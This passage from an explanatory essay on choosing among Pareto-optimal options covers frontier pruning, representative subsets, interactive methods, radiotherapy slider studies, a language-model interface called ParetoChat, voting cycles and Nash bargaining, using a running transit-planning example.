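Frontiers often have ends where a tiny gain on one objective requires a huge loss on another. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp (2026), in *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making*, call these regions practically irrelevant and propose excluding them before the main search. They set a limit, L, on acceptable tradeoffs and reject an option if switching to some alternative would gain more than L times as much on one objective as it would lose on each objective that gets worse. To make pounds and minutes comparable, the planners can measure gains and losses as fractions of each objective's range.

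The transit frontier has a range of £7 billion and 24 minutes. With a cap of 2, D fails because switching to C saves 43% of the cost range and gives up only 17% of the time range. B fails because switching to C gains 58% of the time range for 29% of the cost range. Only A and C remain. Using a cap of 2 means assuming that a minute is worth between £146 million and £583 million. A cap of 1.4 would also remove A, leaving C as the council's only option.

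Because the rule uses ranges, one absurd proposal can change the result. Suppose someone adds a design that costs £21 billion and takes 25 minutes. It fails the cap but still increases the cost range from £7 billion to £19 billion. The same cap of 2 now corresponds to valuing a minute at between £380 million and £1.52 billion, so the council sees C and D instead of A and C. A cap in pounds per minute would avoid this and be easier for a council to debate.

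Excluding the ends of the frontier in advance saves computing time, which was part of Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp's purpose. Their method finds the edges of the acceptable region by solving at most two weighted-sum problems for each objective. But planners can't tell the council what is in a region they never searched, and a city close to its borrowing limit may have good reason to want the cheapest design at almost any sacrifice of time. The cap also becomes weaker as objectives are added, as dominance does, because an alternative can't rule out its rivals as easily if it does much worse on any one objective.

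### Choosing a subset to show

The planners could instead compute the whole frontier and show the council a few examples from it. Boehmer and Wittmann (2025), in *Picking a Representative Set of Solutions in Multiobjective Optimization*, compare three ways of choosing the examples. All three measure the distance between two options by adding up their differences on each objective.

- *Uniformity* is the distance between the two closest options on the list. The aim is to make it as large as possible, so that no two options on the list are alike.
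- *Coverage* is the distance from the worst-represented option on the frontier to its nearest neighbour on the list. The aim is to make it as small as possible.
- *Directed coverage*, which Boehmer and Wittmann introduce, is like coverage but counts only the objectives on which the omitted option is better than its stand-in.

This is how the measures rate every pair of transit designs, with differences again taken as fractions of each objective's range:

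| Designs shown | Uniformity (higher is better) | Coverage (lower is better) | Directed coverage (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.54 | 1.46 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 1.40 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| A and D | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| B and C | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| B and D | 1.46 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| C and D | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.57 |

Uniformity selects A and D, the cheapest and the fastest, which show the council how wide the range is but leave out C, the best design over a wide range of prices. Four of the pairs score equally on coverage because A and B are close enough to represent each other, as are C and D. Directed coverage selects A and C. C is a good substitute for D because it is only four minutes slower, but D is a poor substitute for C because it costs £3 billion more.

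Boehmer and Wittmann then tested the measures against five requirements, or axioms:

| Requirement | Uniformity | Coverage | Directed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Monotonicity*: an option on the list keeps its place if it improves | No | No | Yes |
| *Split-proofness*: replacing an option with two near-copies doesn't put both on the list or disturb the rest | Yes | No | No |
| *Extremism monotonicity*: a listed option with the highest or lowest value on an objective keeps its place if it becomes more extreme | Yes | No | No |
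| *Standout consistency*: the list includes any option whose smallest lead over a rival exceeds every rival's lead over it | No | No | Yes |
| *Outlier consistency*: a list of two or more includes any option farther from all the others than they are from each other | No | Yes | No |

Because uniformity fails monotonicity, improving an option can remove it from the selection. Suppose four bus routes have scores for speed and comfort of (0, 20), (8, 12), (11, 9) and (20, 0), where higher is better, and the council will see three of them. Uniformity selects the first, third and fourth. If the third route's speed then rises from 11 to 14, it moves closer to the fourth, and uniformity replaces it with the second.

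Boehmer and Wittmann consider the first two requirements broadly desirable and the others more a matter of taste. None of the three measures meets both of the first two. Directed coverage does well on monotonicity and standouts partly because it favours options with good totals across all objectives. (One option's lead over another, minus the other's lead over it, equals the difference between their totals.) Directed coverage therefore brings back some of the weighting that presenting a frontier was supposed to leave to the council.

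Computing the best list is easy with two objectives, because the frontier is a single line that software can work along from end to end. Boehmer and Wittmann prove that the problem is NP-hard for all three measures when there are three or more objectives. It is easier if each objective only records yes or no, since five such objectives allow at most 32 different results. In their experiments, standard optimization software still found the best lists for frontiers of up to 200 options, so NP-hardness is not much of an obstacle at moderate sizes.

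Those experiments used 13 standard test problems and six frontiers of simulated agents. Choosing options by different measures produced clearly different lists. When the researchers selected a tenth of each agent frontier, lists chosen for uniformity had directed-coverage scores averaging 2.3 times the best possible, and lists chosen for coverage averaged 1.8 times (lower scores are better). Lists chosen for directed coverage had coverage scores 3.5 times the best possible. Differences in hypervolume were much smaller and nearly vanished once the lists contained a quarter of the frontier. Longer lists represented the frontier better, but the benefit of each extra option fell quickly.

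None of the problems had more than three objectives, and no people chose from the lists. The experiments show that the choice of measure changes what the council sees, but they do not show which measure would help it choose well. Software could take advantage of this by composing lists to win the council's acceptance. Even planners who do not intend this must decide whether to show the council the full range of options or the strongest all-round ones.

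### Charts, sliders and knee points

A scatter plot can show two objectives clearly and three with some effort. Beyond that, planners can draw a separate plot for each pair of objectives, but five objectives need 10 plots and ten need 45. Osika and colleagues note that it is hard to follow a group of options from one plot to the next.

*Parallel coordinates* show all the objectives in one chart. Each objective has its own vertical axis, and each option is a line that crosses every axis at the option's value. If all the axes run from worst at the bottom to best at the top, lines that cross between two neighbouring axes indicate a tradeoff. With ten objectives, only nine of the 45 pairs are next to each other, so someone has to choose the order of the axes. The lines also overlap. Osika and colleagues' chart of a simplified plan for reservoirs on the Nile is cluttered even though it has only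 four objectives. Highlighting the best option on each objective makes the chart easier to read but draws attention to extreme options, which may not be the most suitable.

Some software compresses many objectives into a two- or three-dimensional map that places similar options near each other. Such a map can reveal clusters, but it can't preserve all the distances between options, and its axes no longer represent familiar quantities such as cost. Other software looks for rules that describe groups of options. Osika and colleagues mention the use of decision trees to separate preferred designs from undesirable ones. A council might learn more from a rule such as "every design under £5 billion has fewer than 12 stations" than from a chart with 500 lines.

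Better charts help only to a limited extent. Osika and colleagues cite research that found a limit on how many dimensions people can consider at once. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp regard frontiers with more than three objectives as nearly impossible to visualize and interpret, which is too pessimistic for short lists of designs. Most people could read a table of five designs and seven measures, though they might struggle to choose from it. With hundreds of designs, even four measures are difficult.

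*Navigation* shows one option at a time, with a slider for each objective. Moving a slider brings up another option. With two objectives, setting the cost determines the best possible journey time. With five, asking for a cheaper system doesn't determine whether journey time, noise, emissions or homes should suffer, so the software needs a rule for dividing the loss among them. Users can lock some sliders, but they then have to keep track of the limits they set, as clinicians do when they plan radiotherapy with many sliders.

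Software can also mark a *knee point*, where the frontier bends most sharply and going further in either direction seems to give up too much on one objective for too little gain on another. One common definition draws a straight line between the best options for each objective (or a flat surface, if there are more than two) and picks the option farthest beyond it. Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp explain that a weighted sum would return the same option if its weights matched the slope of the line. On the transit frontier, the line runs from A to D, and the knee is C. The line falls 24 minutes over £7 billion, so calling C the knee amounts to valuing a minute at £292 million. Adding the £21 billion design to the frontier raises that implied price to £760 million and moves the knee from C to D.

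## How one person chooses from the frontier

Even with a readable chart or a short list, somebody still has to pick a design. Suppose the mayor alone decides. With four designs, she can compare A with B, then the one she prefers with C, then the one she prefers from that pair with D. These three comparisons work if her preferences are consistent. If she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, the result depends on the order in which she compares the designs.

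A list of 500 designs would take 499 comparisons. Most methods for long lists are therefore interactive, and they differ mainly in how the mayor tells the software what she wants.

### Stating targets

The mayor may find it easier to name the results she wants than to put a price on a minute. In the *reference point method*, she gives a target for each objective and the software returns the design that comes closest. It measures how far each design falls short of each target, as a fraction of that objective's range on the frontier, and picks the design whose worst shortfall is smallest:

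minimize maxᵢ (fᵢ(x) − qᵢ) / rᵢ,

where qᵢ is the target for objective i and rᵢ is its range. This is close to the Tchebycheff formula, but with her targets in place of the best possible values. With the transit frontier's ranges of £7 billion and 24 minutes, targets of £5 billion and 35 minutes give these shortfalls:

| Design | Cost | Time | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.43 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
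| B | −0.14 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.14 | −0.21 | 0.14 |
| D | 0.57 | −0.38 | 0.57 |

A negative number means the design beats the target. No design meets both targets, and the software returns C, which costs £1 billion more than she wanted but is five minutes faster. In practice, the software also adds a tiny multiple of the total shortfall to the formula, so that it can't return a dominated design when there is a tie.

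If the mayor changes her targets to £4 billion and 40 minutes, she gets B, which no weighted sum would return. If she sets easy targets, such as £7 billion and 35 minutes, the software returns C, which beats both targets, rather than stopping at the first design that meets them.

The mayor doesn't have to state any weights, but the ranges partly determine them. For instance, adding the £21 billion design to the frontier would change the result for targets of £4 billion and 40 minutes from B to C.

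### Improve, keep or relax

NIMBUS, another interactive method, starts from a design the mayor has already seen. As Ceyhan describes it, she puts each objective into one of five classes:

- improve as far as possible
- improve up to a stated level
- keep at least as good as now
- allow to get worse, up to a stated limit
- leave free to change

Suppose she is looking at C and has figures for building cost, running cost, mean journey time and the mean journey time of the worst-served tenth of passengers. She thinks 70 minutes is too long for the worst-served tenth and asks the software to shorten it as much as possible. She wants to keep the running cost at or below £0.10 billion a year, but will let the building cost rise to £9 billion and the mean journey time to 35 minutes. A and B exceed her limit on mean journey time. D and E both meet her conditions, and the software returns E because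 its journey time for the worst-served tenth is 50 minutes, compared with 60 for D.

Because C is on the frontier, she can improve one objective only by letting at least one other get worse. She makes that tradeoff by setting her limits. A common version of NIMBUS turns the same answers into several slightly different formulas and can return up to four designs, which makes it less likely that a quirk of one formula decides the result.

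### What 72 students chose

These procedures work best if people have settled preferences for the software to find. Korhonen, Moskowitz and Wallenius (1990), in *Choice Behavior in Interactive Multiple-Criteria Decision Making*, observed 72 management students in Helsinki making two choices. Each student first picked one of 33 washing machines, described by price, washing time and electricity use. They then picked one of 43 real homes, described by price, location, area, number of rooms and condition. Many of the students were looking for a flat, and the researchers promised them further details of whichever home they chose.

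The students used a program that let them set targets. It drew a line from the current option towards those targets and listed the frontier options it found along the way. The student picked one, then either stopped or set new targets. Students could also return to options they had passed over earlier.

On average, the students stopped after 1.9 rounds for washing machines and 2.3 for homes. Even in so few rounds, 32% of them contradicted an earlier choice of washing machine and 18% contradicted an earlier choice of home. One student, for example, chose a $473 machine with a 65-minute wash from a list that also contained a $395 machine with a 76-minute wash. Both were on the list again in the next round, and the student chose the cheaper one. Two of the researchers suspected that such students weren't taking the task seriously, until they tried the program and contradicted their own earlier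 choices.

These reversals may not be mistakes. The student may have been indifferent between the two machines, and the program required a choice. If the machines were incommensurable, picking either one on either occasion would have been permissible. The student may also have been exploring, though Korhonen and colleagues doubt this because people who explore would probably continue for more than two rounds. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody asked the students whether they wanted to revise their choices.

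Whatever the cause, the reversals are a problem for methods that treat each answer as permanent. Some interactive methods save time by using early comparisons to rule out parts of the frontier. After the first round, such a method could have removed the machine this student eventually chose. Software could instead point out the contradiction and show a question about it, but Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, warn that people can find it distressing to learn that their judgments are less coherent than they thought, and may reject the whole analysis.

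Software that computes a frontier using only weighted sums can hide options that people would choose. Of the 72 students, 42 made their final choice an unsupported washing machine, meaning one that no weighted sum would have picked. Unsupported machines made up about the same proportion of the frontier (12 of 22), so these choices don't show a special preference for them. For homes, a quarter of the frontier was unsupported but only 4 of 71 recorded choices were, so weighted sums would have missed few of the homes people chose.

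Every student started from the same washing machine, and the program's default targets were the best values available for each criterion. Many students accepted those defaults. Korhonen and colleagues could not tell whether this had biased the results, because no group had a different start.

According to Ceyhan's summary of Korhonen and Wallenius's 1997 observations, people go back to options they have discarded, make mistakes, and learn their preferences as they go. They often stop after a few rounds, perhaps because they are satisfied or tired, or because losses affect them more than gains. The option they settle on may depend on where they started.

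### Starting from a bad point

Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains, could produce this dependence on the starting point. Suppose the mayor values a minute at £200 million. Moving from B to C costs £2 billion and saves 14 minutes, which are worth £2.8 billion to her, so C is the better design. But suppose she also feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size:

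- If the software shows her B first, moving to C gains £2.8 billion worth of time, but the extra £2 billion feels like £4 billion. She stays with B.
- If it shows her C first, moving to B gains £2 billion, but the lost time feels like £5.6 billion. She stays with C.

Someone who counts losses double would choose the first design they were shown at any price between £71 million and £286 million a minute. Every move along a frontier makes at least one objective worse, so someone who strongly dislikes losses might hardly move.

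*NAUTILUS Navigator* (Ruiz, Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) avoids such moves by starting from a point so bad that every objective can improve at once. For the transit system, that point would be £9 billion and 50 minutes, the worst cost and the worst journey time on the frontier. The mayor states her targets, and the software finds the frontier design that fits them best and moves towards it, in 100 small steps by default. At each step, she sees the range of costs and journey times she can still reach without giving up any improvement made so far. She can change her targets or the speed, set limits, or go back to an earlier point.

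With targets of £5 billion and 35 minutes, the software moves toward C. A and D drop out almost immediately, because A would mean returning to a 50-minute journey and D to a cost of £9 billion. B drops out after 30 steps, when the journey time falls below 44 minutes, leaving only C.

The mayor therefore loses options instead of money or minutes. This may well be easier to accept, but she is still making a tradeoff. The options at the ends of a frontier disappear first because each is worst on some objective, so a city that might want the cheapest system would have to aim for it from the start or be willing to go back. On a frontier with hundreds of options, the ranges would narrow more gradually, and the mayor would have more warning.

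Ruiz and colleagues base the method on psychological research on loss aversion and *anchoring*, in which people stay too close to the first value they see. They also cite findings that tradeoffs are stressful and can make choices less accurate. They demonstrate the method on a power plant whose managers want to save energy, spend little and earn a good return on the investment. This shows how the method works, but testing whether it reduces anchoring would require people to choose from the same frontier with different starting points.

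### Sliders in radiotherapy

Some of the most detailed evidence on navigation comes from radiotherapy, where a treatment plan has to deliver enough radiation to a tumour while sparing the organs around it. Usually a physician writes a prescription, and a *dosimetrist*, a specialist in designing these plans, looks for a good compromise. The physician may not see the plan until it is ready for approval.

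In radiotherapy software, each slider controls an objective such as the dose to the brainstem. The software calculates a set of plans in advance by minimizing different weighted sums of the objectives. As the sliders move, it blends these plans and immediately updates a picture of the doses. Blending works here, unlike with transit designs, because radiation doses can be added together.

Müller, Shih and colleagues (2017), in *Multicriteria plan optimization in the hands of physicians*, tested what happened when physicians moved the sliders themselves. The study used 22 patients already treated at Massachusetts General Hospital, 12 with brain tumours and 10 with prostate cancer. For each patient, a physician involved in the treatment chose a new plan without seeing the original. Dosimetrists had made the original plans with similar software, so the study compared physicians with dosimetrists,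 both using frontiers, rather than frontiers with older methods. Two weeks later, the physicians compared the two plans for each patient without knowing which was which.

| | Brain tumours | Prostate cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 12 | 10 |
| Average number of sliders | 15 | 9 |
| Physician's average time at the sliders | 16 minutes | 10 minutes |
| First half of cases, then second half | 17, then 15 minutes | 13, then 7 minutes |
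| Estimated physician time in the usual procedure | 20–25 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Physician preferred own plan | 3 | 2 |
| Physician preferred dosimetrist's plan | 6 | 6 |
| No preference | 3 | 2 |

The physicians set different priorities from the dosimetrists. In prostate cases, they did more to protect the bladder and rectum from high doses and accepted weaker coverage of the safety margin around the target. In brain cases, they tended to give the tumour a higher dose and accepted a higher maximum dose to the brainstem. Yet when they judged the finished plans without knowing who had made them, they chose the dosimetrists' plans 12 times and their own 5 times.

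That difference was not statistically significant. If the physicians had tossed a coin in each of the 17 cases where they had a preference, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 14% of the time. They described 13 of the 17 preferences as slight, and they considered every plan clinically acceptable. Müller and colleagues conclude that the two sets of plans were of similar quality.

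Several things other than a change in the physicians' preferences within two weeks could explain this result. The researchers built each frontier from a standard template, whereas the dosimetrists had often adjusted the objectives to the patient, so the physicians may not have been able to reach a plan like the original with the sliders. The dosimetrists were also experienced and knew what the physicians liked, while the physicians had little training with the software. Finally, each slider controls a single number, but a physician judges the whole pattern of doses. Moving a slider to remove a hot spot in one part of an organ may change the dose elsewhere in it.

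A second physician, who had done none of the planning, also compared the prostate plans and preferred the physician's plans by 5 to 3. This shows that two doctors can disagree about the same pair of plans, but not that either would change their mind. Testing that would have required showing the same doctor the same pair twice.

One brain case suggests a change of mind. The physician had compromised a limit on the brainstem dose to get better coverage of the tumour. Two weeks later, the physician had no preference between this plan and the original, and wanted to navigate again to find something halfway between them. This is only one case, but it fits the view that people partly form their preferences during the search. The study as a whole gives better evidence for the more modest conclusion that someone with full control of the sliders won't necessarily end up with the plan they like best.

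Physician-led planning saved dosimetrists an estimated 10 to 20 minutes on a prostate case and 45 to 55 on a brain case. It saved physicians about 30% of their time on brain cases and none on prostate cases. These savings are rough because the researchers estimated the usual times from interviews with staff. They also based the comparison on the physicians' later, faster sessions. Across all the prostate cases, physicians spent an average of three minutes longer than the estimated usual time.

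*Multicriteria optimization enables less experienced planners* (Kierkels, Visser and colleagues, 2015) reports a study in which three novices practised with the sliders on five cases, then used them to make plans for 20 patients with head and neck cancer. They took an average of 43 minutes, compared with an estimated 205 for experienced planners using conventional software. Two oncologists scored the plans blind from 1 to 5 for general quality, giving the novices' plans an average of 3.6 and the conventional ones 3.8. When they compared the plans side by side, they preferred the conventional plan in 60% of cases.

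The novices' plans gave less radiation to one of the main salivary glands, which reduced the estimated risk of a dry mouth from 27% to 19%. Some of them did this by giving too little radiation to the target area near the gland, which the oncologists disliked. Kierkels and colleagues point out that a small movement of the gland's slider would have produced a different plan. The novices could find good compromises quickly, but they needed better instructions about which compromise the oncologists wanted. (The two groups used different software, so the time saved may not be due to navigation alone.)

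Because the oncologists scored the plans separately, they did not know how much further the dose to the glands could have fallen. That may be why they did not give the novices higher scores for reducing it. A frontier could supply that information, but only if the people who judge the plans see it too.

People may not use all the sliders they are given. Howard, Meara and colleagues (2025), in *Advantages and limitations of navigation‐based multicriteria optimization (MCO)*, set 15 objectives for each of ten patients with throat cancer, aiming to protect the muscles used in swallowing, but the planner used only nine of the sliders. The planner followed a fixed order of priorities, starting with the spinal cord and brainstem, then the main targets, then the swallowing muscles. Once the most important values were locked, the remaining sliders may have had little room to move, so the result is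 not evidence that people can handle only nine objectives. Fixing the order in advance also brought part of an a priori method into the navigation.

Average doses to the upper and lower swallowing muscles were 2.0 and 3.4 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation) lower than in the original plans. The tradeoff was that the radiation was less even and fitted the targets less closely, and three plans fell slightly short of the coverage goal for the low-dose target. Navigation took 27 minutes on average, or 40 including the time to compute the plans. Howard and colleagues consider this too long for every patient and suggest keeping the method for complex cases. No oncologist reviewed the plans, so the study shows what can be achieved with the sliders but not whether oncologists would have chosen the same compromise.

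The researchers also computed the set of plans for one patient ten times with identical settings. In seven runs, the software showed that the dose limit for the upper swallowing muscles could be met along with the more important limits. In the other three, it showed that this was impossible, probably because the optimizer makes some random choices. A planner who got one of those three runs might have given up on an achievable limit, and could not have discovered the mistake by using the sliders more carefully.

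The software still has to convert the blended plan on the screen into movements of the treatment machine, so the patient receives a slightly different plan. In Howard and colleagues' study, this conversion changed maximum doses by up to 1.8 gray. For one patient, it pushed the dose near the spinal cord above its limit, and the planner had to start again.

In *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018) raise the concern that the result of navigation still depends on the experience of whoever moves the sliders. They had other software produce a complete plan automatically, then used its doses to guide navigation. Across 60 patients, this reduced the average dose to the larynx by 10.5% and to the swallowing muscles by 8.4%, with little change elsewhere, but it added about five hours of planning time per patient. The automatic plan also determined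 the objectives used to compute the frontier, so the improvement may have come from a better frontier rather than better choices on it.

### Narrowing the choice

Software can remove some of the options before a person chooses. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, tested this with 1,600 people who played a game about controlling wildfires. At each turn, the player had to choose from a smaller set of actions selected by a trained AI agent. Players with this help did about 30% better than players on their own and over 2% better than the agent playing alone, even though the agent was much better than unaided players.

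Players and the agent together can do better than either alone because the agent removes poor moves while players still use their own judgment. The fewer actions the agent offers, the more influence it has, and if it offers only one, it makes the whole decision. Straitouri and colleagues developed an algorithm that learns from results how far to narrow the choice.

This result applies only partly to frontiers. The game has a measure of success, so the researchers could tell which moves were poor and how much narrowing helped. A frontier has no such measure until somebody supplies preferences. If software removed design A because most cities regret building cheap systems, it would be applying other cities' preferences to this one. It would be safer to narrow the list by something the mayor has already decided, such as a range of acceptable prices for a minute.

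The options that remain can also influence the choice between them. Consumer researchers have described an *attraction effect*, in which adding an option that is clearly worse than one existing option, but not worse than another, makes people more likely to choose the first. Showing design E to the mayor might make C look better, because C beats E on both cost and time, while A does not. Removing dominated designs takes away the most obvious decoys, but not designs that only just survive the filter. A design that cost £7 billion and took 29.9 minutes would be on the frontier because it is slightly faster than C, but its main effect might be to make C look like good value.

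### Asking in plain language

Targets, classes and sliders require people to state their preferences in a form the software can use. ParetoChat, which Ceyhan described in October 2026, lets them type ordinary requests. One language model classifies each message as a request for a new option, a comment on the last one or a request for a summary. Another looks up the objectives and the options found so far, and turns the request into settings for conventional optimization software. After the software has run, a third explains the result and the settings that produced it. The language models don't calculate any objective values.

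In one conversation about delivery costs and times, the requests led to these settings:

| Request | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Balance both objectives equally | Equal weights | €9,000, 36 minutes |
| Get the delivery time to around 30 minutes | A target of 30 minutes | €25,000, 34 minutes |
| Find something in between | Equal weights, with both objectives kept between the two earlier results | €14,000, 35 minutes |

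The second answer involved a judgment that the user might not have noticed. The user asked for a delivery time of 30 minutes and got 34, although an option with exactly 30 minutes existed at €100,000. Ceyhan defends the result because the user had earlier asked for balance. But a user who gets this answer could easily conclude that 30 minutes is impossible.

When a user asks for something "in between" or "around" an earlier result, ParetoChat can limit each objective from above and below, but the lower limits can exclude better options. If the mayor asked for a transit design costing around £7 billion and the software searched only between £6.5 billion and £7.5 billion, it would return E, although C is cheaper and faster. Ceyhan accepts this risk because the limits let users focus on part of the frontier, and suggests that users ask whether anything dominates the result.

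To compare ParetoChat with older methods, Ceyhan had another language model play the decision maker. This artificial user could learn how much it liked an option only after seeing it, from a hidden scoring formula. It had up to 15 turns to find the option it liked best. The problems involved packing items into a limited space or dividing them into groups. These are the results when the hidden score was a weighted sum, with 30 runs for each method on each kind of problem:

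| Problem | Options viewed: NIMBUS | Options viewed: targets | Options viewed: ParetoChat | Best option found: NIMBUS | Best option found: targets | Best option found: ParetoChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing, 2 objectives | 14.0 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 22 | 7 | 15 |
| Packing, 3 objectives | 17.8 | 18.1 | 6.1 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| Packing, 4 objectives | 14.8 | 19.5 | 5.6 | 3 | 14 | 5 |
| Grouping, 2 objectives | 10.5 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 17 | 19 | 20 |

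The user looked at far fewer options with ParetoChat than with the other methods, mainly because ParetoChat returns one at a time while the others can return several. ParetoChat did about as well as the alternatives with two objectives, but clearly worse than the target method with three or four. It also did worst on all four kinds of problem when the hidden score gave extra weight to large shortfalls instead of being a weighted sum.

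Some of the gap came from stopping early. When Ceyhan made the artificial user continue for at least 15 rounds, it found the best option in 9 of 30 runs with three objectives, up from 1, and in 7 with four objectives, up from 5. It then went through about 11 options on average. Judging by the students in Helsinki, who stopped after about two rounds, few people would continue that long. People also have no fixed formula to consult, as the artificial user does. Ceyhan says the scores are for comparing methods and do not capture everything that makes a person accept a result.

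Ceyhan also tried ParetoChat on past data from Just Eat Takeaway, where software has to assign hundreds of orders to couriers. The three objectives were total delivery delay, total pickup delay, and the total time couriers spend travelling to pickups. The company's software accepted only weights or a strict order of priorities.

In one city, the user asked for the lowest possible delivery delay, which calls for putting that objective strictly first. ParetoChat instead gave it a weight of 0.8 and returned a total delay of 288 minutes. When the user asked it to go lower and to state the minimum it could achieve, it used the same weights and returned the same result. When the user asked again, it raised the weight to 0.9 and got 285 minutes. It switched to strict priorities only when the user named that method. The result was still 285 minutes, but with more pickup delay and no improvement elsewhere,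 so the previous option dominated it. This happened because the company's optimization software does not guarantee the best answer.

A later request went wrong less visibly. The user asked for something between two earlier results, and ParetoChat chose weights between theirs:

| | Pickup delay (minutes) | Delivery delay (minutes) | Travel to pickups (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One earlier result | 4 | 288 | 633 |
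| The other earlier result | 5 | 439 | 429 |
| New result | 8 | 321 | 529 |

The new result lies between the other two on delivery delay and travel time, but its pickup delay is worse than both. Choosing weights between two earlier settings therefore doesn't guarantee that every measure will fall between the earlier results.

ParetoChat shows its settings with each answer so that users can correct it. This helps users who know that a weight of 0.8 is not the same as strict priority, but the system is meant for managers who find weights hard to interpret. They would be more likely to catch this kind of error by comparing the new figures with the two earlier results.

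## How a group chooses from the frontier

Suppose a committee of three, representing finance, transport and business, has to choose the transit system. If they accept the planners' figures and all prefer lower cost and shorter journeys, the frontier settles part of their argument in advance. Nobody needs to defend design E, and everyone knows that C costs £4 billion more than A and shortens the mean journey by twenty minutes. They can still disagree about whether saving twenty minutes is worth £4 billion, and further computation on the same figures can't resolve that disagreement.

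### Majority votes that go in circles

To keep things simple, the committee sets B aside and ranks the other three frontier designs:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | A | C | D |
| Transport | C | D | A |
| Business | D | A | C |

The business member wants the fastest system, D. If the city can't afford D yet, this member would rather build A and save up for D than spend £6 billion on C, which would rule out D for a generation.

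Finance and business prefer A to C, finance and transport prefer C to D, and transport and business prefer D to A. Every design therefore loses to another by two votes to one. Comparing designs in pairs works for a mayor with consistent preferences, but the committee's majority preferences form a cycle even though each member's preferences are consistent. If the committee votes on A against C first, A wins and then loses to D. If it starts with C against D, the final winner is A, and if it starts with D against A, the final winner is C. A chair who knows the members' rankings can therefore get any of the three designs chosen by setting the order of the votes.

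This can't happen if each member puts a fixed price on a minute of journey time. For any two frontier designs, there is one price at which they tie, and everyone with a higher price prefers the faster one. The member with the middle price is therefore always on the winning side. With prices of £100 million, £500 million and £1 billion, C beats every other design. No price produces the business member's ranking, because any price high enough to put D first also puts C ahead of A. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter from Stanford University, covers the wider class of *single-peaked* preferences, where each person has a favourite point on a line and likes options less the farther they are from it on either side. For these preferences, rules based on the median give nobody a reason to misreport what they want.

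A third objective can bring the cycles back, even when nobody's preferences are unusual. Suppose a member for the outlying districts replaces the business member, and each member cares about one objective:

| Member's concern | B | C | E | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building cost (£ billion) | 4 | 6 | 7 | B, C, E |
| Mean journey (minutes) | 44 | 30 | 34 | C, E, B |
| Mean journey, worst-served tenth (minutes) | 55 | 70 | 50 | E, B, C |

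B beats C, C beats E, and E beats B. A and D each lose to at least one other design, so no design beats all the others.

Other voting rules have problems of their own. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and three options, no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a consistent group ranking from any combination of individual rankings.
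- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order for any two options depends only on how each person orders those two.
- No one person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the first condition. The *Borda count*, which gives points for each place in a ranking, fails the third. With two points for first place and one for second, A, C and D tie on three points each. Now suppose E returns to the ballot, and the rankings become A, C, E, D for finance, C, D, E, A for transport and D, A, C, E for business. With three, two and one points for the top three places, C wins with six, against five each for A and D, even though everyone still ranks A, C and D in the same order and prefers C to E. Removing dominated designs first would prevent this result, but adding another frontier design can also change the winner. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*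 (2026) surveys similar failures in methods that train AI systems on the preferences of many people.

Under Arrow's theorem, a group can still reach agreement if its members persuade each other or trade concessions on other matters. The theorem applies only to methods that use rankings, which leave out how strongly anyone prefers one design to another.

### Bargaining over the frontier

The mathematician John Nash proposed a method in 1950 that does use strength of preference. Each member gives a utility, a number for how good an outcome is, to every option and to the *fallback*, which is what happens if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution is the option with the largest product of gains over the fallback:

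maximize (u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × (u₃(x) − d₃),

where uᵢ(x) is member i's utility for option x and dᵢ is that member's utility for the fallback. Options that leave anyone worse off than the fallback don't count. Here are some invented utilities, with the existing buses as the fallback:

| | A | C | D | Existing buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Transport | 3 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
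| Business | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Product of gains | 8 × 2 × 4 = 64 | 4 × 9 × 2 = 72 | 1 × 7 × 8 = 56 | – |
| Sum of utilities | 19 | 20 | 21 | – |

Bargaining selects C, although adding the utilities would select D. D has a low product because it leaves the finance member barely better off than the buses would. Using the product also means nobody has to decide whether a 10 from finance means as much as a 10 from transport, because the chosen option stays the same if one member multiplies all their numbers by ten.

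The choice depends heavily on the fallback. If the finance member gives the existing buses a 5 instead of a 2, D drops out because that member now rates it below the fallback, and A beats C by 40 to 18. People therefore get more of what they want if they can manage without an agreement, or can convince others that they can. Voting has a similar weakness. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which *Aggregation* also covers, shows that any non-dictatorial rule for electing one of three or more options sometimes rewards people who misreport their preferences.

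Nash's full method also allows the committee to choose by lottery. With the original utilities, the best lottery gives A a chance of about 40%, C 15% and D 45%, and raises the product of expected gains from 72 to about 124. C, which won when the committee had to pick one design, is now the least likely of the three. Few councils would want to defend to voters a random choice between a £2 billion system and a £9 billion one.

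Wolfert thinks that software should do this kind of aggregation and return the single option that best fits everyone's preferences. The group would decide faster, but a unique answer shows only that the formula has a unique maximum. From the same utilities, one formula gave C and another gave D, and the members might disagree about the formula as much as they did about the designs.

### Allocating livers

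When a donor's liver becomes available in the United States, an allocation rule determines how far it may travel. Wider sharing can reach sicker patients and reduce differences between regions, but it costs more, and the liver spends longer without a blood supply. Wang describes a study of this tradeoff in which Bertsimas and colleagues ran hundreds of policy configurations, drawn from seven kinds of scheme, through a national simulation based on past registry data.

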